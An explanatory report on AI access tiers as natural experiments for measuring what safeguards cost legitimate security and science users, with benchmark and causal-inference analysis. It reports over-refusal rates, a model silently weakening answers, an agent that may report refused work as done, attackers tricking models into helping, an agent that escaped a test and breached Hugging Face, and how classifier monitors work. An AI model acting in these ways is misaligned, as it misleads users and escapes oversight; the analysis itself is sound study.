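# Tiered and Vetted Access Programs as Natural Experiments on the Cost of AI Safeguards

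## What comparing access tiers could reveal

An access tier is a level of access to an AI model with its own safeguards and entry requirements. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving help its developer considers too risky. During 2026, the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded tiers that give computer security professionals lighter safeguards once the company has checked their identity and purpose. Similar programs exist for biologists. People who pass these checks are called vetted users, and everyone else is a standard user, who gets the generally available model with its normal safeguards. Because people in the same line of work now use closely related models under different restrictions, comparing the two groups might show how much the safeguards hinder people with good reasons for their requests.

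### Why safeguards catch legitimate users

The same security skills serve legitimate and harmful purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the announcement of the company's first security tier, gives the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example. A programmer who wants to patch the code might type that, and so might a thief who has copied someone else's code and wants a way in. Asking users about their purpose doesn't reliably separate the two, because attackers lie. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, attackers in recent breaches tricked models into treating the attacks as legitimate defense.

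Honest users may even do worse by explaining themselves. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts that student teams wrote while defending live networks in an American college competition. Models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorization, such as by saying the writer was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. The prompts that mentioned authorization may have concerned riskier tasks, but when the researchers deleted the mention and kept the task, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the wording itself mattered. However, they describe rewording the prompts that models had refused, and retrying those prompts can only lower the rate, even if the wording has no effect.

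Developers restrict models at different points. They can train the model itself to refuse certain requests. They can also add a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags. Rerouting to a less capable model is called fallback, and AsiaOne reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 handles security questions this way. Developers can also remove hazardous text from the training data so that the model never learns the material.

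How much a comparison of tiers can reveal about a restriction depends on how easily a company can lift it for one customer. Classifiers are easy to lift because the company can loosen them for a single account without changing the model. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers with reduced blocking classifiers, while the safeguards on the company's public models "block most cyber work". Refusals are harder to lift because they are trained into the model, so a company may need to train a second version, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes this variant of GPT-5.4 as refusing less and also being able to do more, such as examining compiled software without its source code. No account setting can restore knowledge a model never learned, so comparing tiers of one model reveals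 almost nothing about the cost of removing training data.

The idea of restricting who can use a model, as well as what the model can do, is older than these programs. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, argued that developers should keep models on their own servers and let people use them remotely, without handing over a copy that anyone could modify. A developer worried about its model giving medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the text in and turn away users who want diagnoses. The second approach is much closer to what today's tiers do. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. OpenAI approved its users one by one and classified uses as safe, forbidden or case-by-case. The same chapter mentions "tiered access for different types of actors" as an option. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) proposed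 privileged access of this kind for academic researchers, with standard, transparent rules on who gets it.

### Four measures of cost

In July 2026 an AI agent that had escaped from a test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to read the attack logs, which meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the safeguards on commercial models blocked these requests. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff then ran the analysis on their own machines with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download. They noted that this also meant the attacker's data, including the passwords and keys in it, stayed within the company.

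What did the safeguards cost Hugging Face? The answer depends on what one counts:

- A blocked request is a single question that gets no answer, or a weaker one from a fallback model.
- A failed task is a piece of work that the user does not finish.
- Lost time is the hours that go into rewording, switching models or working by hand.
- Lost output is what the world goes without: a flaw left unpatched, a study not done.

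Hugging Face completed the analysis even though many of its requests were blocked. Bianco (2026) writes in *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece for the security group Cisco Talos, that changing models delayed the response, but doesn't say how long the delay was or identify any resulting damage. Bianco makes a fair point that Hugging Face works with downloadable models for a living, and that a company without that skill might have been unable to finish.

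Blocked requests are the easiest of the four to count, because developers already log them. The usual measure is the completion rate, the share of requests a model answers rather than declines, regardless of the answer's quality. Campbell and colleagues instead measured refusals and found that models declined 291 of the students' prompts, or 12.2%. The refusal rate was 43.8% for securing system settings, 34.3% for malware analysis, and zero for reading logs. All three models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. They are also probably too high, because the researchers' automatic detector found refusals in 50% of a sample of 200 answers, while hand labeling found them in 35%.

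The same paper's methods section describes a correlation between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, but the results section does not report it. Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because a team under heavier attack asks more questions about malware, meets more refusals and also scores worse, whether or not the refusals lowered its score.

A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose an analyst sends 100 requests and a safeguard blocks 12. The analyst rewords seven of these and gets answers, takes three to another company's model, does one by hand in two hours, and gives up on the last. The completion rate on the first attempt is 88%, but only one task in 100 has failed, and the analyst has lost a little over two hours. Whether a flaw stays unpatched depends on facts that aren't in any log: whether the abandoned request concerned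 a real flaw, whether a colleague found it anyway, and whether the software's owner had anyone free to write the patch. The flaw might also have mattered little. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* cites security experts who argue that many of the vulnerabilities AI tools find are neither new nor easy to exploit.

Counts of blocked requests can also understate the damage. People who expect a refusal stop asking, so their questions never appear in the logs. A request answered by a weaker fallback model may count as completed even if that model missed a flaw the stronger one would have found. Campbell and colleagues also warn that an AI agent working alone, unlike a student at a keyboard, may fail at a refused step and still report the job as done. Estimates of lost output based on completion rates can therefore be too high or too low, and the rate alone isn't enough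 to determine which.

### Natural experiments and selection bias

Measuring lost output requires knowing what the same people would have achieved under different safeguards. The standard tool is the randomized trial, in which researchers assign people to groups by chance so that the groups are alike on average at the start. *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a chapter of the textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, describes the American polio vaccine trial of 1954. Roughly 200,000 children got the vaccine and about as many got a placebo, with 33 cases of polio in the first group and 115 in the second. Because chance alone decided which children got the vaccine, the vaccine was the only plausible explanation for a gap that large.

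No lottery decides who enters an access tier, so the tiers offer at best a natural experiment, a comparison created by events or rules rather than by a researcher assigning people to groups. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, give the example of Scotland, which set a minimum price for alcohol in 2018 while England did not. Researchers could then compare how alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions changed in the two countries. Some scholars reserve the term for cases where the assignment is as good as random. Craig and colleagues prefer the broader meaning because "as good as random" is hard to define and describes only one end of a range.

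Access tiers are natural experiments in the broad sense but not the narrow one, because users decide whether to apply and companies decide whom to admit. *Natural Experiments* (Craig, Katikireddi and colleagues, 2017), an earlier review by some of the same researchers, treats this kind of selective exposure as a key challenge and advises starting from a clear theory of what determines who is exposed.

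The econometrics chapter *The Experimental Ideal* shows the trouble with an American health survey. On a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), people who had spent a night in hospital during the past year rated their health at 2.79 on average, and people who had not rated theirs at 2.07. Taken at face value, hospitals make people ill. The likelier explanation is that sick people go to hospital. The chapter splits any such gap into two parts, which for access tiers read:

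observed difference = effect on the admitted + selection bias

The effect on the admitted is the average change that lighter safeguards cause among those who receive them. Selection bias is the part of the difference that comes from who is in each group. To see why the two add up, write Y₁ for what a team achieves with lighter safeguards and Y₀ for what the same team achieves with normal ones. Each team has both numbers, but the world only ever reveals one of them. With E for an average, the observed difference is

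E[Y₁ | admitted] − E[Y₀ | not admitted]

Subtracting and adding E[Y₀ | admitted], the output the admitted teams would have had without access, changes nothing in the total and gives

(E[Y₁ | admitted] − E[Y₀ | admitted]) + (E[Y₀ | admitted] − E[Y₀ | not admitted])

The left bracket is the effect on the admitted and the right one is selection bias.

Suppose, as an invented example, that admitted teams fix 30 flaws a month and other teams fix 12, a difference of 18. If the admitted teams are larger and more experienced and would have fixed 22 flaws a month under normal safeguards, the effect of access is 30 − 22 = 8. Selection accounts for the other 22 − 12 = 10, so a press release that credited all 18 to access would overstate its effect.

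The effect of access depends on how many of their 30 monthly fixes the vetted teams would have made without it. The example puts that number at 22, but nobody observes it. If it were 29, access would add only one fix a month, and if it were 12, access would account for the whole gap of 18 between the two groups. Researchers estimate the number from a comparison group, which should resemble the vetted users in everything except their lighter safeguards. The teams that fix 12 are a poor comparison group because they were weaker from the start.

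The bias can also make a program look less effective than it is. In the hospital survey, it hid whatever good the treatment did. Something similar could happen with access if teams join in the middle of a crisis, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI brought it into its trusted access program after the July break-in. A group with many such members might fix fewer flaws than its peers in its first months, even if access helped all of them.

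Even if the figure of 8 is correct, it measures the effect of everything that comes with admission. Where vetted users also get a more capable model or free computing credit, those benefits account for part of the 8, so the cost of the safeguards alone is smaller.

### Admitted and excluded users

The effect of access on admitted users shows what would be lost if a company closed the program, but most of the public argument is about widening it. AsiaOne reports that Hugging Face co-founder Clement Delangue demands powerful, unrestricted models for all defenders and "not just a few selected ones". The relevant number for that proposal is the effect on legitimate users who are still outside the program. The statistical literature distinguishes these two effects. *Variance estimation for the average treatment effects on the treated* (2022) connects the effect on recipients with withholding a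 treatment from people who now get it, such as antidepressants from pregnant women who have a prescription. In *A framework for causal inference* (2020), the effect on the untreated is the one to estimate when the plan is to move people from the standard treatment to a new one.

The two can even have opposite signs. Causal Inference: The Mixtape gives the example of a perfect doctor who knows how long each of ten cancer patients would live after surgery and after chemotherapy, and who always picks the better option. Surgery adds an average of 4.4 years for the patients who receive it, but would have shortened the others' lives by an average of 3.2 years. Someone who knew only the outcomes would see that the surgery patients lived an average of 0.4 years less than the chemotherapy patients, which is not the effect of surgery for either group.

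Lighter safeguards are unlikely to hurt excluded defenders that badly, but their gains could differ a good deal from those of admitted teams. Say that 100 excluded teams fix 12 flaws a month each and would fix 15 with access. Admitting them all would yield 300 more fixes a month. Using the admitted teams' gain of 8 fixes per team would overestimate this at 800, and using the raw difference of 18 between admitted and excluded teams would overestimate it at 1,800. This example assumes that the teams with the most to gain applied first, which is plausible since applying takes effort. But a small team with no malware specialist may need the model more than a large one does, and may also never apply.

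Every comparison of this kind faces three problems. The first is self-selection. Vetted users chose to apply, so they differ from other users before they get access, often in skill or motivation that no record captures. The second is small cohorts, in which a few members can skew the average. Axios reported that about 40 organizations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, and one exceptional team among 40 can shift the result by more than the effect under study. The third is non-disclosure. Outsiders lack the data because the companies hold the usage records and security teams have good reasons not to discuss flaws they have not yet fixed.

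## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the same model with different safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations that defend widely used software. Both have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Both cost $10 per million tokens (short chunks of text) that a user sends and $50 per million that the model writes. The arrangement resumed after a suspension of both models in June and continued with version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single underlying model, now priced at $8 and $40.

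### How fallback works

Fable 5's classifiers cover four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic made the coverage broad on purpose, and at launch it rerouted most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at first. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* adds that some legitimate scientific and security work could also be sent to the weaker model.

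Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes two-step cybersecurity screening. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic. Anything suspicious goes to a separate AI model, and both verdicts count in deciding whether to stop the conversation.

What happens next depends on how the user reaches Fable. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Programmers who use Fable through its API get a reason for the block but no answer, unless they have set up a fallback themselves. As of November, they still had to do so, according to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

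The notice helps anyone measuring what users lose to the safeguards, because users can count notices but not answers that are secretly weakened. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened answers about building frontier AI without telling the user, and that Anthropic switched to open fallback after developers protested.

Anthropic removes safeguards for each vetted group only in that group's field. Partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defenders of critical software, use Mythos 5 without the cyber classifiers. Anthropic planned a separate program for biologists that removes the biology and chemistry classifiers but keeps the cyber ones. A study of Mythos users would therefore have to record which classifiers were removed for each user.

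### What the pair holds constant

Comparisons between access tiers usually mix several differences. If GPT-5.4-Cyber gets better results, for example, its extra abilities could explain them just as well as its fewer refusals. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same abilities and price, and Anthropic keeps both groups' data for 30 days. Only the classifiers and the users differ, which makes this the cleanest contrast available between access tiers.

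Both versions have the same trained-in refusals and the same gaps in their training data, so comparing them measures only the effect of the classifiers.

The difference in users is still a serious problem. Glasswing partners are specialists who look after important software, while Fable's users include students, accountants and novelists. Comparing the partners before and after June 9 doesn't help much either, because they had used Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, since April. The main change for them on that date was a new model.

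Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set grading method, avoid selection bias because Anthropic can run the same task with the classifiers off and then on. It can therefore observe both Y₁ and Y₀, which nobody can do for a security team. But benchmark tasks may differ greatly from the work that vetted users do.

### Benchmarks with the classifiers off and on

Anthropic has published scores for both configurations on a handful of benchmarks:

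| Version | Benchmark | Type of task | Mythos (off) | Fable (on) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 95.5% | 95% | 0.5 |
| 5 | SWE-bench Pro | Harder problems of the same kind | 80.3% | 80% | 0.3 |
| 5 | OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding work on a command line | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
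| 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Harder command-line work, much of it scientific | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |
| 5.2 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research workflows | 75.3% | 74.6% | 0.7 |

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the most informative benchmark because Anthropic also reports how often the classifiers fired. It has 89 tasks, and each model attempted every task five times, for 445 trials per model. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, a classifier fired and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Opus 4.8 working alone scored 82.7%.

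These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a fallback lowers the score. If Fable did as well as Mythos in the trials without a fallback, the other 20.9% account for the entire 3.7-point loss, and their scores fell by an average of 3.7 / 0.209, or about 18 points. That is surprisingly high, because Opus alone trailed Mythos by only 5.3 points over the whole benchmark. At that rate, the fallbacks would have lowered Fable's overall score by just 1.1 points. Perhaps the classifiers trigger most on tasks where Opus is unusually weak, or perhaps changing models halfway through a task itself lowers performance. The result could also be due to chance. If one treats the trials as independent, the standard error of the 3.7-point gap is about 2.3 points, so a true gap of 1 point is quite possible.

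The gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is based on more data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports ten attempts at each of 66 tasks for Mythos and fifteen for Fable. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for the gap, so the true gap is probably between 0 and 10 points. A gap of 5 points is large compared with the differences between neighboring models. Mythos 5.1 led the weaker Opus 5 by 8.6 points on this benchmark, and Fable 5.1 led it by 3.5.

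In a footnote, Anthropic attributed the gap to its cyber safeguards, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog about software. paddo objects that the tasks don't involve cybersecurity. If that is right, users lost these points without gaining any protection.

For version 5.2 the difference is only 0.7 points. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, another product page, attributes it to tasks where the safeguards intervene. A gap that small is hard to distinguish from noise on this benchmark, where Anthropic gave a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per score for the previous version. The two gaps also come from different benchmarks, so comparing them doesn't show that the safeguards reduced performance less in November than in September.

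None of these pairs covers security work. Anthropic published no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5, on the grounds that the classifiers fire on all such tests and that the results would nearly match those of Opus 4.8. It also left Fable 5 out of its version 5 results for ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block such tasks. The published gaps therefore show how much the classifiers hinder people who do ordinary coding and science. Estimating the effect on security workers requires combining other figures.

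### The cost of a fallback in security work

Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive cyber tasks in a mode that blocks flagged requests instead of handing them to Opus 4.8. Fable made no progress on any of the tasks, though nobody tried to evade the classifiers. On ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. A user could therefore do a fair amount of work before being blocked.

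These results are evidence of protection, as Anthropic says. But they also show how much help the safeguards withhold from penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems and who do much of the same work as attackers. When the safeguards block a request, these testers lose all the help the model could have given.

With fallback the user still gets an answer, so the cost is smaller. For a given type of task it is roughly

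loss per request = chance of a flag × (success rate of Mythos 5 − success rate of Opus 4.8)

Blocking amounts to setting the success rate of Opus 4.8 to zero.

The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 varies greatly by task. In CyberGym, a model gets a short description of a known vulnerability and has to reproduce it. Mythos 5 succeeded in 83.8% of 1,507 tasks and Opus 4.8 in 78.1%. For flagged requests of this kind, falling back to Opus 4.8 therefore lowers the success rate by only 5.7 points, while blocking lowers it by 83.8.

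The results are very different in Anthropic's Firefox test, run jointly with Mozilla, where the model has to turn a known crash into a working exploit. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so falling back to Opus 4.8 is almost as limiting as blocking the request. The search for unknown flaws in open-source projects falls between these two cases. Mythos 5 found at least a crash in 80.0% of the targets and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. A maintainer who wants to confirm a reported bug therefore loses little when Opus takes over, while a tester who has to prove that attackers could use the bug loses nearly all of the model's help.

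These gaps may understate what standard users lose. Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 for dual-use security work together with its Cyber Verification Program, which vets security users. This suggests that the public version of Opus 4.8 also blocks some of that work. When it does, the request is blocked again after the fallback, and the user loses as much as if there were no fallback.

How much capability users lose to the safeguards also depends on which model Anthropic picks as the fallback. By September, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 98.0% of the Firefox trials, and Opus 5 did so in 52.4%. Fable 5.1 still sent flagged cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8, which trailed Mythos 5.1 by 89 points. Using Opus 5 instead would have cut the gap to 46 points without any change to the classifiers, but it would also have given the better model to attackers whose requests were flagged.

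### What the 5% figure hides

On the day of the release, Anthropic reported that the classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The "early data" behind this figure must therefore come mostly from people who had access beforehand. Even if the figure holds for the public, it is an average over all users, most of whom never ask a chatbot about malware or viruses, and the rate could be higher among those who do.

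In an invented example, 4% of all sessions trigger a classifier. Security workers account for 5% of sessions, and 60% of theirs trigger one, which contributes 0.05 × 60 = 3 percentage points to the overall rate. The remaining point comes from the other 95% of sessions, so everyone else has a rate of about 1%. Anthropic's statement would be true and most people would have no reason to complain, but security workers would meet a fallback in most of their sessions.

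The loss in finished work is just as concentrated. If each fallback lowers the chance of success by 18 percentage points, as in the rough estimate from Terminal-Bench, security workers lose about 11 points per session and everyone else loses about 0.2. The average loss of 0.7 points over all sessions doesn't represent either group well.

An overall rate puts hardly any limit on the rate in a small group. If 4% of all sessions trigger a classifier, a group with 5% of the sessions could have a rate as high as 80%, and a group with 4% or fewer could trigger one in every session. Finding the actual rate for a group would require a breakdown by type of user or type of work, which Anthropic's launch announcement doesn't include.

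Sessions are also an awkward unit because they differ so much in length. If each turn had a 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, a 10-turn chat would trigger one about 1% of the time, and a 1,000-turn automated job about 63% of the time. Anthropic recommends Fable for long jobs. The 20.9% rate on Terminal-Bench is consistent with longer sessions triggering classifiers more often, although the kind of task may explain it just as well.

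Counting affected sessions can also exaggerate the effect of the safeguards. When Anthropic ran teams of Fable 5.1 agents on ProgramBench, the fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs, but under 1% of all turns. By the measure Anthropic used at launch, all of those runs with a fallback turn would count as affected. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, by contrast, a single flag switched the rest of the task to Opus. Two products with the same share of affected sessions could therefore differ greatly in how much work the fallback model does.

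### Users who stop asking

Anthropic makes the stronger claim that Fable 5 performs "effectively the same" as Mythos 5 in the other 95% of sessions. This is plausible for the answers themselves, since the weights are identical and the scores on SWE-bench and OSWorld hardly differ. But the safeguards may still disadvantage these users, because the safeguards also influence which sessions take place.

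Suppose the invented case above involves 1,000 sessions a month. Security workers account for 50 of them, and 30 of those trigger a classifier. The other 950 sessions produce 10 triggers, so the total is 40, a rate of 4%. The security workers learn from this and take 25 of their 30 flagged jobs to another company's model the next month. Anthropic now counts 15 triggers in 975 sessions, a rate of 1.5%. The rate has fallen by more than half, although the classifiers are as strict as before and Fable isn't giving anyone more help.

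Some users surely behave this way. Hugging Face did when it moved its analysis of the July attack to GLM-5.2. Anthropic steers dual-use security work toward Opus 4.8, and sessions that begin there don't count as Fable sessions. Teams that expect to end up with Opus also have a financial reason to start with it, since Axios reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models.

Biologists had similar reasons to stay away. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi listed the "sometimes comically" wide biology fallback among the drawbacks of a model that otherwise seemed the best available. Users can keep avoiding a model after the restriction that drove them away is eased. Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), but a biologist who gave up on Fable in June benefits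 only if they hear about the change and come back.

Other people stay with Fable and leave out the sensitive part of their request. A programmer might ask for help with code without mentioning a suspected security hole in it. That session runs without a fallback, so it counts as unaffected by the safeguards even if the hole never gets fixed.

How much these users lose depends on their alternatives. Someone who leaves because a fallback seems likely has presumably found something better than the fallback. If the alternative is in fact better, they lose no more than they would have by staying with Fable, apart from the trouble of switching. For tasks like those in CyberGym, the loss might be very small. People who drop the question altogether may lose much more, since they get no help from any model.

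Neither group appears in Fable's logs, but vetted access could reveal some of the missing questions. If a team sent 20 security requests a week to Fable and sends 80 to Mythos after admission, part of the increase, but not all of it, probably consists of questions it had been holding back or taking elsewhere. Teams may well apply just when a large security job is coming up, in which case their requests would have risen anyway.

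## OpenAI's Daybreak tiers and the gap in completed requests

In August 2026 OpenAI reported how often its models answered a set of advanced security requests in different access tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, answered 1.5% for standard users and 2.0% for vetted users in a tier called Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol for security specialists in a stricter tier called Daybreak Red, answered 95.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber also differs from Sol in its training, so this gap is harder to interpret than a difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are one model with different classifiers.

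### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

The program began in February 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that restrictions meant to prevent harm had "historically created friction for good-faith work". Teams that needed even more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, counts four security models that OpenAI released over the year, beginning with GPT-5.4-Cyber in April.

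By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a publicly known flaw in web software. When a user asked for a program that demonstrates the flaw, the safeguards on the standard GPT-5.5 flagged the chat, or the model declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the program but declined to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview version for defenders of critical infrastructure, ran the attack.

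OpenAI reorganized the program in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the Blue tier as the starting point for most defenders, with general-purpose models for work such as malware analysis and checking patches. The Red tier adds specialized models for work such as penetration testing.

GPT-6 Astra, a more capable general-purpose model, followed in September. According to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026), OpenAI limited Astra's security uses to code review and patching. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of Red customers.

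### Which safeguards apply now

At the end of November, OpenAI's help page listed these combinations:

| Model | Standard users | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Normal safeguards | Lighter | Lighter |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Normal | Normal, unless the organization also has Red | Lighter |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Normal | Normal | Lighter |
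| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Lighter, existing customers only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Lighter |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Lighter, with separate approval |

Blue membership therefore doesn't change the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. Blue members can use that model with normal safeguards or return to an older model, such as GPT-6 Sol, with lighter safeguards. In August, Blue membership lightened the safeguards on OpenAI's flagship model, so a study that pooled Blue members from August and November would average two quite different treatments.

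Red now also allows a same-model comparison, because its members use GPT-6.2 Astra with lighter safeguards and everyone else uses it with normal ones. The August completion rates predate that model.

Approved teams get lighter safeguards only after an administrator enables Daybreak for the user or project. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, Daybreak is off by default, so the user also has to switch it on. If approved teams used Daybreak for a quarter of their requests, the average benefit across all their requests would be a quarter of the average benefit on the requests where they used it. A single team can also make some requests with lighter safeguards and some without. But people will tend to switch Daybreak on for requests they expect the model to decline, so the two sets of requests would differ even if the safeguards were the same.

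Individuals can apply only for Blue, because Red is for organizations. OpenAI requires individual applicants to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and log in with a physical security key. A comparison of members and nonmembers measures the combined effect of the lighter safeguards and these procedures, which take members some time and probably discourage some people from applying.

### The completion rate test

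OpenAI calls its measure the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The requests involve exploit chains (several flaws combined into one attack), authentication bypass (getting past a login), privilege escalation (gaining more control over a computer than an account should have) and other advanced work. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialized model, completed 57.3% of the requests. OpenAI ran every model at the highest reasoning level available to the public.

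In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how many requests there were, who wrote them or how it decided whether an answer was complete. It also doesn't say whether the GPT-5.5-Cyber that scored 57.3% was the May preview or a June update that had more training. OpenAI promised a system card for GPT-5.6-Cyber "at a later date".

If each model got one attempt at each request, the test must have included at least 199 requests to produce all four percentages after rounding. With exactly 199, Sol would have answered three requests under normal safeguards and four in Blue. The difference between those two tiers could therefore be one request, which could easily be chance because a model's answers vary between attempts. The set could also be much larger, or smaller if OpenAI averaged several attempts.

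It is also unclear how many of the requests should be answered. One published sample is a request for a tool that reads protected browser data without triggering the computer's permission prompts, with no indication of whose computer it is. A low completion rate on dual-use requests like this one combines the burden on legitimate users with the protection against attackers.

### Why Blue barely changes the rate

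A request to Sol is subject to both the screening around the model and Sol's own trained refusals. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes part of this screening for GPT-5.6: a fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity or biology for a slower AI check, while other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through. OpenAI wrote in August that Blue removes the screening for security requests, but the trained refusals remain.

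For standard users, the completion rate is

share Sol is willing to answer × share of those that pass the screening

Blue's 2.0% is an estimate of the first factor. The second factor is then 1.5 / 2.0, or 75%, so the screening blocked about a quarter of the few requests that Sol would have answered. It may also have flagged all the other requests, but that wouldn't affect the result, because Sol would have declined them anyway.

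The measured effect of one safeguard depends on which others are still in place, so we can't conclude that the screening lowers security workers' completion rate by half a percentage point. Suppose the screening flags 90% of the requests in the test. If OpenAI applied it to GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model could complete at most 10% of them, and removing the screening would then raise the rate by at least 85 points. OpenAI didn't publish a rate for GPT-5.6-Cyber with the standard screening, so the screening's effect on a model that refuses less remains unknown.

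The choice of requests matters just as much. OpenAI created the test to measure how much Red reduces refusals, and filled it with the kind of work that Sol tends to decline even without screening. The announcement gives no completion rate for the other work that Blue is meant for. The May example suggests that the middle tier can make a large difference for that work, since GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote a demonstration that the standard version wouldn't.

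Each tier's apparent value depends on the mix of requests. Suppose a hypothetical team sends 95 defensive requests and five advanced ones a week. Standard users get answers to 80% of the defensive requests, and members of either tier get answers to 98%. The rates for advanced requests come from OpenAI's test. The team gets about 76 answers a week under normal safeguards, 93 in Blue and 98 in Red. Blue, which looks nearly useless on OpenAI's test, adds 17 answers, and Red adds only five more. For penetration testers who send mostly advanced requests, Red would account for nearly all of the gain.

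### Why Red changes two things at once

GPT-5.5-Cyber was at first a fairly clean test of trained refusals. OpenAI said in May that the preview was "primarily trained to be more permissive" and that it did not expect the preview to beat GPT-5.5 on every security evaluation. Comparing the preview with GPT-5.5 under Trusted Access would therefore have shown mostly how much the refusals reduced GPT-5.5's usefulness.

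That changed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reports that the June update was both more permissive and more capable, scoring 85.6% on CyberGym against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. On ExploitGym, which requires a model to turn known flaws into working exploits, the update scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. These gains don't measure skill alone, because a model that declines fewer tasks can score higher without being more capable.

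OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for both purposes from the start. Its advantage over Sol therefore has two parts. Write c for the completion rate and q for the share of completed requests in which the answer works. The share of all requests that end in success is c × q. With Sol in Blue as model 0 and GPT-5.6-Cyber as model 1, the difference is

c₁q₁ − c₀q₀ = (c₁ − c₀)q₀ + c₁(q₁ − q₀)

The first term is the gain from fewer refusals at Sol's level of skill, and the second is the gain from better skill.

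OpenAI's test gives completion rates of c₀ = 2% and c₁ = 95%, but neither value of q. If half of GPT-5.6-Cyber's answers work, it succeeds on 47.5% of all requests. If 40% of Sol's answers would work, fewer refusals account for about 37 points of the gain over Sol and better skill for 9.5. If only 20% would work, fewer refusals account for about 19 points and better skill for 28.5. The effect of refusals is therefore twice as large in the first case, even though the completion rates are the same in both.

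The missing number is how well Sol would do on requests that it declines. The 2% it does answer are a poor guide, since they are few and probably the mildest. The other evaluations in the August announcement help a little, though their results are mixed:

- On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat both Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had rebuilt the test environment, so these results aren't comparable with the June scores.
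- In a search for unknown flaws in open-source software, it did better than Sol in Blue. The grading covered how serious the flaws were and how accurately the model judged and described them.
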